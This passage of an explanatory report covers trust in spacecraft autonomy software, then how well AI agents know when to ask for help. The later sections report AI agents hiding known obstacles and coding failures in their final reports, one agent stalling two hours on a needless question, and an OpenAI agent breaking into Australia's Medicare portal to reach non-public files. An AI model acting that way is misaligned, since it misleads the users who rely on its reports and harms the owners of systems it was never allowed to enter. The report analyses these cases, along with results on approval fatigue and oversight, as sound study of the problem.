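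When the team asks for this correction, the rover first points where it was told to and takes a close-up picture. AEGIS finds the feature in the picture and adjusts the aim. The camera's view is only about 1 degree wide, so at 3 metres the correction can move the laser's aim no more than about 2.6 centimetres from the centre. Francis and Estlin report that by March 2018 AEGIS had improved the aim every time the team used this mode, and had sometimes prevented a miss. The main disadvantage is the extra time needed to take and analyse the picture.

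AEGIS can change a person's command only in a limited way. The team decides when to allow it and what kind of feature to look for, and AEGIS changes only the laser's angle. If it chooses the wrong feature, the laser hits a different part of roughly the same spot.

### Checking, adjusting and refusing

Software that receives a command can respond to a possible mistake in three ways.

| Response | Question | Example |
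|---|---|---|
| Checking | Is the command valid under rules that people set in advance? | ChemCam's software blocks a direction too close to the Sun |
| Adjusting | Is there a better way to achieve what the command is for? | AEGIS moves the laser onto the intended vein |
| Refusing | Should the spacecraft obey a valid command at all? | A spacecraft ignores a permitted turn because it predicts a bad result |

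A failed check stops a command under a rule that people wrote. They can predict when the rule will apply and can often suspend it, as Curiosity's team does when a hill blocks the Sun. A refusal can look the same because it also stops a command, but in a refusal the software relies on its own judgment about a command that breaks no rule.

The boundaries are not always sharp. Remote Agent's planner could drop low-priority goals, such as pictures of some asteroids, when there wasn't time for every goal. It was skipping something people had asked for, but people had set the priorities, so this was closer to adjusting.

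The wrong addresses sent to Mars Global Surveyor were real and held settings, so a test of the command's format would probably have passed them. A better check would have required each command to include the value it was meant to replace. The orbiter could then have rejected the upload because those values did not match the ones stored at the wrong addresses.

For Voyager 2, making antenna changes temporary might have worked better than checking the commands. If any new antenna direction had expired unless Earth confirmed it within three days, which is longer than the 37-hour round trip, the probe would have returned to its previous direction without having to evaluate the command. This would not have saved Mars Global Surveyor. Its corrupted antenna setting applied only in emergencies, so the link kept working after the upload, and the team would probably have confirmed the change.

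### Should a spacecraft be able to refuse?

One argument for letting a spacecraft refuse a command is that it may have better information than the people who sent it. Their information is at least one signal delay old and may be days old. Rules also cover only the mistakes someone foresaw, and a spacecraft that executes a fatal command cannot be repaired afterwards.

However, the spacecraft's own information may be wrong. Mars Global Surveyor's fault protection misdiagnosed the solar panel, and a lost message left Remote Agent with false information about the ion engine. Software that acts on such errors may reject good commands as readily as bad ones.

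Fatal commands are also rare, so most of the commands that even an accurate system refused would be good ones. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy the spacecraft, and the software recognizes 90% of such commands and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the others. For every 10,000 commands, it would prevent 0.9 disasters on average and refuse about 10 good commands.

If losing the spacecraft counts as 1,000 points and losing a day's work to a wrong refusal counts as 1, refusal saves 900 points and loses 10. This assumes that the good commands it blocks are routine. Commands that rescue a spacecraft are often unusual, and software may flag them as suspicious for that reason. If one of the ten wrongly refused commands was the only way to save the mission, refusal would do more harm than good.

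Delay makes this worse because people cannot quickly explain their commands. If Voyager 2 had refused the command to turn its antenna back, the team would have learned of it only after 37 hours, if at all.

A reasonable compromise is to let the spacecraft pause a command that looks dangerous, report why, and carry it out if people send a separate confirmation. This works for commands that can wait for another round trip, such as changes to stored settings, but an urgent rescue command or a command during an engine burn may be useless by the time the confirmation arrives. For those, fixed checks that engineers have already tested are safer than a judgment made on the spot.

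Autonomous software should be least able to refuse the command that switches it off, because people may need that command when the software's judgment has failed. On Deep Space 1, the manager program could carry out this command even if Remote Agent was stuck. It would also have carried out a mistaken stop command, but because the ordinary flight software was ready to take over, the mistake would probably have wasted only some of the experiment's time.

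## Extending trust in steps

A stop command helps only after people notice a problem, and on a distant spacecraft they often notice late. The teams behind Earth Observing-1 and Curiosity limited the harm new software could do by widening its authority in steps, starting with tasks where a mistake would matter little. Twice, the Earth Observing-1 team also had to decide how long to wait for an explanation after a serious fault.

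### Five steps on Earth Observing-1

Engineers usually do most of their testing on a testbed, a copy of the spacecraft's computer connected to simulated instruments. Earth Observing-1 had only one small testbed, which did not reproduce the satellite very well. The team developing the autonomy software paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones. The first took six months to arrive, and a year passed before the last was fully working. Chien and colleagues write that even these fell far short of what a mainstream NASA mission would have.

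The team therefore had to do some testing in orbit, and it tested the components separately before combining them. Sherwood and colleagues give the dates of these tests.

| Date | What the software did for the first time | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Looked for clouds in images | The cloud detector alone |
| May 2003 | Sent commands to the satellite | Start-up, message links, logs and a calibration of the Hyperion camera |
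| July 2003 | Carried out plans that CASPER, the planner, had made on the ground | Images, turns and radio contacts |
| January 2004 | Planned observations on board | Goals from the ground, each with a target location and a few camera settings |
| April 2004 | Ordered new observations based on its own analysis | The whole cycle, from taking an image to planning the next one |

Each test added one kind of authority to something the team had already tried. The May calibration was a "dark" one, taken without light, so a mistake would probably have spoiled the calibration and little else. By July, the executive program that issued the commands had already worked in orbit, so if a plan had failed, the engineers would have had good reason to suspect the plan first.

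The July test also let people inspect a complete plan before the satellite carried it out. In January they gave that up and sent only goals. In April they also stopped choosing every target themselves, but by then taking a picture was familiar and only the reason for taking it was new.

Sherwood, Chien and colleagues report in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* that the team declared the technology validated in May 2004, after 20 experiments in orbit. The team ran four tasks five times each: planning and taking an image, sending data to Earth, selecting data on board, and taking an image and then choosing a new target.

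Even if all five runs of a task succeed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The tests showed that the software could do each task, and most of the evidence that it was reliable came later. By early 2006, the software had taken more than 4,000 further sets of data and had completed over 400 cycles in which it analysed an image and ordered another observation.

### A recorder switches off

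In November 2003, between the third and fourth steps, the satellite's data recorder powered off near the end of an observation that the new software was controlling. The satellite was out of contact, so nobody saw it happen.

The software's developers at JPL and the satellite's operators at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center agreed to investigate by analysing the data the satellite had sent, rerunning the observation on a testbed under varying conditions, and checking certain fault responses. If they found no cause within three weeks, the flight tests would continue anyway.

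They also planned how to continue. The satellite would photograph one of its own ground stations, so it would be in contact during the observation. If the recorder failed again, engineers would receive data from the satellite as the failure happened.

They found the cause after two and a half weeks, so they didn't have to use that plan. On the testbed, the processor had been about 80% busy at the end of a recording. In orbit it was 100% busy, which left no time for a background task that scrubs the memory (reads through it and corrects errors). When that task had waited more than eight seconds, a fault response turned the recorder off.

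The team discovered this response only by reading the code, because it was missing from their documentation. It was also much stricter than it needed to be. The scrubbing task had to go through the memory a certain number of times every 24 hours, so a pause of several seconds did no harm. The team changed the response to record an error message instead of cutting the power. That was reasonable for short pauses, but if scrubbing ever stopped for much longer, somebody would have to read the message.

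### A crash while nothing was happening

By January 2005, the software had run the satellite for about a year and taken 800 images. The team had at first tested new versions with a wide range of simulations, but for later versions this took months and revealed little, so by then the team had begun to concentrate on testing whatever had changed.

Soon after one of these new versions went into use, the planner crashed during an apparently idle period, again with no ground contact. A fault response restarted the second processor, which ran the autonomy software, and the satellite returned to conventional control.

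This time the team agreed to analyse the data, try to reproduce the crash on a testbed, and examine all the code that was new or changed in that version. The operators were very comfortable with the software by then, and suggested restarting it after two weeks even without a diagnosis.

The engineers could not find the cause in the data or reproduce the crash, but a code review revealed the bug. A new program that summarized science data had been writing its summaries to the wrong memory address, in an area that belonged to the planner. The damage had no visible effect until the planner later tried to use that memory, which is why the crash came when the satellite seemed idle.

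### Flying again without an explanation

The best argument for a deadline is that a rare fault may not leave enough evidence to explain it. The team can then either keep the software off indefinitely or let it run and collect better data if the fault returns. After the recorder failure, the planned observation of a ground station would have collected that data if the fault had returned. It also helped that the team agreed on the deadline early, before anyone was tired of waiting.

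Both faults had also ended safely. The recorder lost power and the planner restarted, but the satellite's main processor and its old fault protection kept working.

A deadline is justified only if the tests done before it make the worst explanations less likely, because time alone doesn't make a satellite safer. Suppose a week of flight tests is worth 10 points and the fault has a 20% chance of returning in that week. If each recurrence has a 1% chance of destroying a satellite worth 10,000 points, the expected loss is 20 points, and the software should stay off. If the tests before the deadline reduce that 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 2 points, and flying the software is the better choice even though nobody knows the cause of the fault.

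It is hard to know how much the tests have reduced the risk. The testbed gave the wrong processor load in the first investigation and failed to reproduce the crash in the second, so finding no fault there was weak evidence that none existed. A program that overwrites memory can also behave differently from day to day. This one crashed the planner in January, but it might instead have changed a number in a plan, and the satellite would have depended on its other checks to catch the mistake.

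The shorter deadline in 2005 is harder to defend than the three weeks in 2003. A year of good results had made the team confident, but most of those results came from earlier versions, and the fault had appeared with a new one. Good results with old code are weak evidence about a program that was not part of it, and the cause of the fault turned out to be among the changes.

A deadline like this seems sensible when other protections limit the damage and the team has a safer way to resume, as it did in 2003. It would be a poor rule for software that could fire an engine, because one recurrence might end the mission.

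### From watching everything to "lights out"

At first, the team monitored every aspect of the new software's operation. Later it monitored the satellite about as closely as a conventional one, and by 2005 it was moving towards "lights out" operation, with nobody watching most of the time.

Monitoring the software less closely took more engineering than the team had expected. Engineers had to work out the smallest amount of information that would still show what the software was doing, then automate its collection, delivery, processing and display. The 248-byte reports mentioned earlier were one result. The team had to revisit this work as its confidence grew, because the level of detail it needed changed.

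Planning on the ground also changed. Before, a representative of the US Geological Survey chose the scenes each week, and a planner then scheduled the satellite's turns and wheel adjustments and resolved conflicts by hand. With the new system, people still ranked the targets, but software selected the ones that would fit and scheduled the turns, wheel adjustments and data transmissions. A website turned the scientists' choices into goals for the satellite, and the system emailed the relevant staff at each step.

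This also made late changes easier. Under the old system, the team typically chose observations 6 to 12 days ahead. It could change them one to three days ahead, but this took so much manual work that the team made such changes for relatively few events. With the new system, scientists began to commonly make requests two days ahead.

The JPL developers could automate all this only because they had spent years learning how the satellite was run. They made many trips to Goddard, often long ones, including for every major checkout. Meanwhile, the operators learned how the software worked. Chien and colleagues think this contact helped the two groups understand each other's competing motives and agree on what to do after the faults.

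#### What it saved

The mission manager estimated that the annual labour cost of ground operations fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million. Sherwood and colleagues attribute this drop to the onboard software and ground-system automation combined.

A later, more detailed estimate is lower. The operations team added up the cost of each job with and without the software, assuming in both cases about 100 observations a week and the ability to switch to an urgent target within 24 hours.

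| Annual cost | Without the software | With the software | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and command preparation | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

This estimate is probably the better guide because it keeps the service the same and shows where the savings came from. For example, automatic uploads meant that fewer operators had to work at weekends. The team also had some evidence that the lower budget was realistic, since it had operated the satellite within that budget from October 2005 to February 2006.

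Both estimates cover only operating costs. A mission deciding whether to build something similar would also have to count the cost of developing and testing the software. Saving a million dollars a year would pay for the three testbeds within months, but the software would take longer to pay for.

#### Operators who were bolder than developers

By 2005, some of the developers had become strongly averse to risk, and members of the operations team were often more willing to test the software aggressively.

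Chien and colleagues connect this with how long the two groups had worked together, but don't explain it further. The developers may have learned how many things could go wrong on a satellite. They also had more at stake than this one mission. Sherwood and colleagues write that losing the satellite because of the software would have been a huge setback for onboard autonomy in general.

The operators had less to lose because the satellite had already made many times its original goal of 1,000 data collections. They also benefited directly from the software, which took over tedious work. Their boldness may have been a fair judgment of the risk, or they may have grown comfortable because nothing bad had happened for a while. The January 2005 fault is some evidence for caution, since it appeared after a year of successful operation.

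### Curiosity's path to the laser

AEGIS, the software that picks rocks for Curiosity's instruments to study, began as a JPL research project in the early 2000s. Its developers tested it on research rovers outdoors before NASA allowed it on Opportunity. It pointed only a camera on that rover, so a bad choice would waste a picture, but on Curiosity it would aim a laser powerful enough to damage the rover.

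The team first tested AEGIS on Curiosity's twin on Earth. They checked the safety rules and confirmed that AEGIS could run alongside the rover's usual background work. They then installed the software on Curiosity in October 2015.

The checkouts on Mars started with decisions that had little or no effect. Francis and Estlin describe how AEGIS first processed images under various conditions and selected targets, and how the team gradually gave it more authority to act on its selections. In the last checkouts, it chose a target, pointed ChemCam at it and fired the laser in a series of pulses, as in a normal measurement.

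The team assessed the results after each round before going further. Francis and Estlin give no pass marks for these rounds, so it is hard to tell how good the results had to be. *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*, by Francis, Estlin and colleagues, shows two early runs, on sols 1184 and 1187, around the beginning of December 2015. One used the wide view of a navigation camera and the other used ChemCam's own close-up camera. In both, AEGIS chose two targets and obtained ChemCam data on them without help from Earth.

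The checkouts finished by February 2016. They took months partly because the rover had other work, including a carefully planned study of sand dunes in January. Once the checkouts were done, the mission's scientists and the teams operating the rover and ChemCam had some training, and routine use began in May.

The scientists needed this training because they had to learn how to use the results as well as set the scene profiles. For instance, if a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has already measured one after the drive, the team can spend the next sol on the other two. *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2018) describes changes in both daily procedures and the strategy for exploring.

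The team soon used AEGIS on almost every drive when there was enough power, according to NASA JPL (2017). By 11 May 2026, JPL had counted 596 targets that AEGIS had selected on Curiosity. Despite nearly seven years of use on Curiosity, the team introduced AEGIS on Perseverance in stages. It used the system there for more than eight months before introducing the version with adjustable settings in February 2023.

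AEGIS received much less authority than the software on Earth Observing-1. It never took over the rover's schedule or driving. That probably made it easier to accept, because scientists could let it use an otherwise unused hour after a drive without giving up any measurement they had planned.

### Methods that scientists can follow

Europa Clipper would offer fewer chances to build trust this way. Each of its 46 planned flybys would be different, and a feature that appears on one may never appear again. The researchers who proposed ranking software for the mission therefore tried to make it easy to trust from the start.

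Wagstaff and colleagues chose simple methods for two reasons. They used a fixed temperature limit to detect warm patches and a circle fitted to the moon's outline to detect plumes. First, the spacecraft's processor runs at no more than 200 megahertz, which is too slow for the large neural networks that now dominate image analysis. Second, planetary scientists and spacecraft engineers could understand these methods without being experts in machine learning. Wagstaff and colleagues write that "Interpretability is essential for adoption and trust."

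Mission engineers normally check in advance what a spacecraft will do, but they can't do that fully if its actions depend on what it finds. With a simple rule, they can at least work out how the software would respond to a given image. They can also see the rule's weaknesses, such as the cooler patches that a fixed temperature limit will miss.

But a readable method isn't necessarily accurate, and the plume detector missed many plumes. If a more complicated method found many more, a mission would have to decide whether the extra discoveries were worth using a method that is harder to understand. Europa Clipper's slow processor largely ruled out more complicated methods, but future missions with faster processors will have to make that choice.

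Wagstaff and colleagues also want to describe performance in terms that matter to the mission. Machine-learning researchers usually report measures such as precision, the share of flagged items that are genuine. A mission scientist may care more about how many of the images that reach Earth contain a plume, or how many flybys the mission needs to meet its goals.

Their plan to leave the first flyby to people and test the software on that flyby's data gives up little, since it is only one of 46. The test should also expose serious problems, such as a camera that behaves differently from the simulation. It would not show how often the software misses rare events such as plumes, because a single flyby may not include one.

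### When a plan contains probabilities

The earlier cases involved existing software, but JPL has also studied how people might work with much more distant spacecraft that plan for themselves. According to NASA JPL, a workshop there in October 2017 had two main concerns: trust among operators and scientists, and how autonomy would change the preparation of commands.

In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) ran a three-day exercise about an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Four of the six participants worked on real JPL missions. The other two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario.

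On the first day, participants learned that an earlier flyby had revealed an unexpected plume. They wanted to photograph it on the next flyby, but this conflicted with existing plans, and the plume might have disappeared by then. So they told the spacecraft to photograph the plume only if its software still detected it. In the exercise, the software detected the plume and the spacecraft photographed it. The researchers then made the camera reset, which left time for only the less important of the two older targets.

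The planning tools ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how likely each observation was to succeed. When a new plume observation reduced an older observation's chance of success from almost 100% to 70%, the scientist responsible for the older one felt that the change had undermined it. The group then looked for a compromise that would not use the autonomy at all.

That reaction is understandable. A scientist whose observation is in a conventional plan can expect to get the data. With onboard planning, the team ranks the observations without knowing exactly where the cutoff will fall. An observation with a 70% chance of success may still be a good use of the spacecraft, but the scientist who requested it bears the whole loss if it fails.

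The timing of the predictions also mattered. Participants first saw rough predictions and assumed the spacecraft could not make all three observations. Detailed simulations later showed a 2% chance that it could. One scientist said a team might spend a month arguing over which observation to drop before learning this. Although the chance was small, the researchers decided to show detailed predictions earlier. Some scientists also pointed out that the probabilities came from models of places people know little about, so a precise percentage could be somewhat arbitrary.

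Another JPL study, *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), observed how Mars rover teams explain their intentions to each other during planning, because an autonomous spacecraft would need to receive those intentions in some form. Geologists, atmospheric scientists and instrument engineers often have to negotiate before they know what they want the rover to do, whereas much research on autonomy assumes that people have already stated their goals perfectly.

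### Working out what the software did

After the spacecraft has acted, the team has to decide whether it behaved properly. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* why this is harder when the spacecraft uses an onboard planner instead of a script. Engineers can predict a scripted spacecraft's state at each moment and compare it with the data, but with a planner, a small change in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different day that is still acceptable.

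The proposed tools would keep the simulations run during planning and find the ones that most resemble what happened. Engineers could then compare the spacecraft's behavior with those simulations instead of with a single forecast. Participants in the 2021 exercise used the predictions in much this way, and one suggested that the predictions could help fill gaps when some data had not arrived.

Castano and colleagues also recommend creating the role of "autonomy engineer" for someone who understands both ordinary operations and the planner. NASA JPL advises including this person when the team prepares commands and when it studies the results, because a decision is hard to judge without knowing what the team intended. On Earth Observing-1, the developers who spent long periods at Goddard filled a similar role.

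NASA JPL reports that in a later exercise covering two rounds of planning and analysis, the tools for preparing commands helped users gain trust in the autonomy. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own tools on an imaginary spacecraft, and in the 2021 exercise the tools were only mock-ups that a facilitator operated. More trust is also not always better, since a mission needs people who trust the software when it is right but still notice its mistakes.

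Castano and colleagues describe a failure that would test this well. A planner can hide a weakening component by planning around it. If a battery slowly loses capacity, the software may drop a few low-priority tasks each day and complete the rest. Every plan looks successful, so the engineers may not notice the battery until the planner has nothing left to drop.

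## How well AI agents know when to ask

An AI agent can hide a problem by working around it, like the planner that hides a failing battery. If it cannot find a file it needs, it may finish the job without that file and report success. Even a user at the same computer, with no signal delay, can't help if they aren't watching and the agent never asks.

Researchers have tested how well AI agents know when to ask by giving them incomplete instructions and counting their questions. AI companies have also published figures on how often agents pause in everyday use and how carefully people read the agents' requests. By late 2026, the best models asked more sensibly than older ones, but there were still many times when they should have asked and didn't.

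### Why overconfident agents ask too rarely

To decide whether to ask, an agent needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. Its estimates are calibrated if they match its success rate. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, while an overconfident one might succeed on only 60%.

The threshold rule for a link with spare capacity also applies here. An agent should ask when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from asking. If a mistake loses 10 points, a question loses 1, and an answer always prevents the mistake, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%.

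The table shows two agents that follow this rule on 500 invented tasks, 100 at each level of difficulty. The overconfident agent reports a fifth of its true chance of failure.

| True chance of success | Overconfident agent's estimate | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.6% | Proceeds, 2 mistakes | Proceeds, 2 mistakes |
| 92% | 98.4% | Proceeds, 8 mistakes | Proceeds, 8 mistakes |
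| 80% | 96% | Asks | Proceeds, 20 mistakes |
| 60% | 92% | Asks | Proceeds, 40 mistakes |
| 40% | 88% | Asks | Asks |

The calibrated agent asks 300 questions and makes 10 mistakes, for a total penalty of 400 points. The overconfident agent asks only 100 questions but makes 70 mistakes, for a penalty of 800. Even an agent that asked about every task would do better than the overconfident one, with a penalty of 500.

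The overconfident agent already asks when it is unsure, so telling it to would not help. But its overconfidence is consistent, so its developers could raise its threshold to 98%, and it would then make the same decisions as the calibrated agent. If it were just as confident on the tasks it fails as on the ones it completes, no threshold could separate the two.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this idea to a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The small model keeps updating its estimate of how likely it is to succeed, based on signs of uncertainty in its output, and hands over the task when doing so has a higher expected value than continuing. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were poorly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether the signs of uncertainty from current models are calibrated well enough for the method to work in practice.

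Models also differ in how much risk they accept before asking. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured this with yes-or-no predictions, where a model could either act on its own answer or escalate. The threshold for escalating differed by 25 percentage points between two Qwen3.5 models and by 38 between OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. With a 38-point difference, one model might ask for help whenever its chance of being right fell below 90%, while the other would ask only below 52%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold, so a company that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its agent asks.

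### Tests that leave something out

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give an agent all the information it needs and check whether it succeeds. To test whether it knows when to ask, researchers remove some of the information and give the agent a way to request it.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides "blockers" in its tasks, which are gaps that the agent can fill only by asking. A language model plays the part of a knowledgeable colleague. If a question targets a blocker, the agent gets the answer, and otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score combines two measures:

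precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent asks five questions, and the three relevant ones resolve two of the blockers. Its precision is 60% (three of five questions were relevant) and its recall is 50% (two of four blockers were resolved). Its Ask-F1, which combines the two, is 0.55. An agent that resolved all four blockers but asked 40 questions, only four of them relevant, would score 0.18.

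The formula prevents an agent from getting a high score by asking about everything, but it gives precision and recall equal weight no matter how serious a mistake would be. If the missing information is which database to delete, 36 needless questions may be worth asking to get the right answer.

Three other benchmarks show how often particular models ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing details. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone. The agent should look up some of the missing information in the user's history, and only the user knows the rest. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who leave some requirements unsaid.

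| Benchmark | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | Sessions with at least one question | GPT-5.2 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 23%, Gemini 3 Flash 0% |
| *iPrefBench* | Recall on information that only the user has | 44.3% for the best result |
| *PersonaCUABench* | Information tasks on which the agent asks for clarification | GPT-6 Astra 23.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, all others 5% or less |

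The *iPrefBench* figure is the clearest evidence that agents ask too little, because it covers only information the agent could not have found elsewhere. Even the best result missed more than half of it. The other two rows are harder to judge. An agent can sometimes succeed without the missing detail, so the ideal rate may be well below 100%. Still, a model that never asked in 100 sessions probably guessed wrong at least once.

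When agents did ask questions, they often asked late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of its actions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%. If the answer shows that an early assumption was wrong, the agent may have to redo much of its work.

An agent may also fail to notice that anything is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested five models on complete tasks, on corrupted versions of those tasks, and on the corrupted versions with a chance to ask questions. If the agent asked a relevant question, it received the full original task. In some failures, the agent had to put something in one of several boxes and picked the wrong one without asking for the missing sorting rule.

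### Questions that don't help

Needless questions are harder to count than missed ones, because someone has to decide whether the agent could have managed without asking. *PersonaCUABench* gives a rough idea of how common they are. When simulated users asked to review an action first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. When users told the agent to go ahead, it still asked in 16% of cases. Some of those questions were probably needless, though others may have concerned something the user forgot to mention.

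Asking did not reliably improve the results either. When the researchers compared runs of the same task, four models did better in the runs where they asked a question, and five did worse. One reason is that the simulated users sometimes gave bad answers. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent would have done better to check the website first and then ask whether 2024 would do.

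Real users can also get questions they cannot answer. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a complaint from Theo Browne, who tried the model before its release. Browne asked it to build a video game level. Two hours in, it reported that it was blocked because it could not determine which of two file names one of its own helper programs would use.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when the goal is unclear, agents' success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points if they received the information they asked for. The estimated gain is much larger when part of the goal is missing than when the goal is only ambiguous. Agents may find it easier to notice missing information than a second meaning in a sentence.

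Clarification did much less to stop agents from breaking constraints, the rules about how they may do a task. The success rate was almost 34 percentage points lower when a constraint was missing from the instructions than when it was only ambiguous, and clarification would narrow that gap by only 0.1 points. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it does not suspect exists. This result is discouraging for safety, since many of the worst mistakes an agent can make involve breaking a rule.

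The number of questions also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and gives it standing instructions. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and the same model may ask more or less often in another product.

### Pauses and interruptions in everyday use

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code required users by default to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval.

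New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share rose to more than 40% by users' 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by saying no, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who have turned approvals off have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt.

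The figures don't prove that people learn to trust the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reproduces the text of Anthropic's study, notes that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since those who had a bad early experience may have stopped using the product.

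AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, though this may be true only of complex tasks. The count doesn't show whether those pauses came at the right moments, so it can't measure how well they protected users.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Asking about every action can fail for the same reason as Deep Space 1's early alarms, most of which were false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

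Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But many users had stopped looking at requests altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

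To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automatic classifier for dangerous actions.

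| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers also got worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

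Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. People protecting their own work might do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

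The difference between commands and plans suggests that people's attention is better spent reviewing plans than individual commands. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it concerns something they understand. The fiftieth command may be a line of code that means little without the previous 49.

### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can also fail to escalate in its final report, which may be the only part of several hours' work that the user reads.

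OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem under "Blocker Deception".

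*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary from the safety report that refers to "known obstacles". The agent had this information and left it out, whereas in the question-asking benchmarks the agent may not have noticed a gap. If an agent can open only two of the three spreadsheets a user wants in a sales report, and totals those two without saying so, the result can look just as plausible as the correct total, so the user may have no reason to check it.

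Owen relays a news report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but gives neither the rate nor the model it was compared with. Owen points out that doubling matters much less if agents rarely hide failures to begin with. An increase from 1% to 2% would call for occasional checks, while an increase from 20% to 40% would make the agent's reports close to useless.

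OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This fix is easy but applies only to Codex, so a company that uses the same models in its own software would need to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

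OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal of another agency, Services Australia, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

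OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data. But at least twice, the agent continued when it should have stopped. When it couldn't access the first agency's data, it could have reported that the information was not publicly available. When it found the weakness in the Medicare portal, it could have reported the weakness instead of using it.

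People then took three months to pass the news to those who needed it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
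| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other government bodies have been told | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI had documented the breach. The company found it in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, which suggests that no alarm had alerted anyone at the time. Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email.

The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and its staff took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with the message. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the prime minister criticized how slowly OpenAI disclosed the breach. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. But even a prompt warning could have sat unread in that inbox for a day or more.

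This agent lacked the usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often public products do something similar. But it shows that a company can run so many agents that it doesn't learn of a serious action until weeks later.

### Training models to ask

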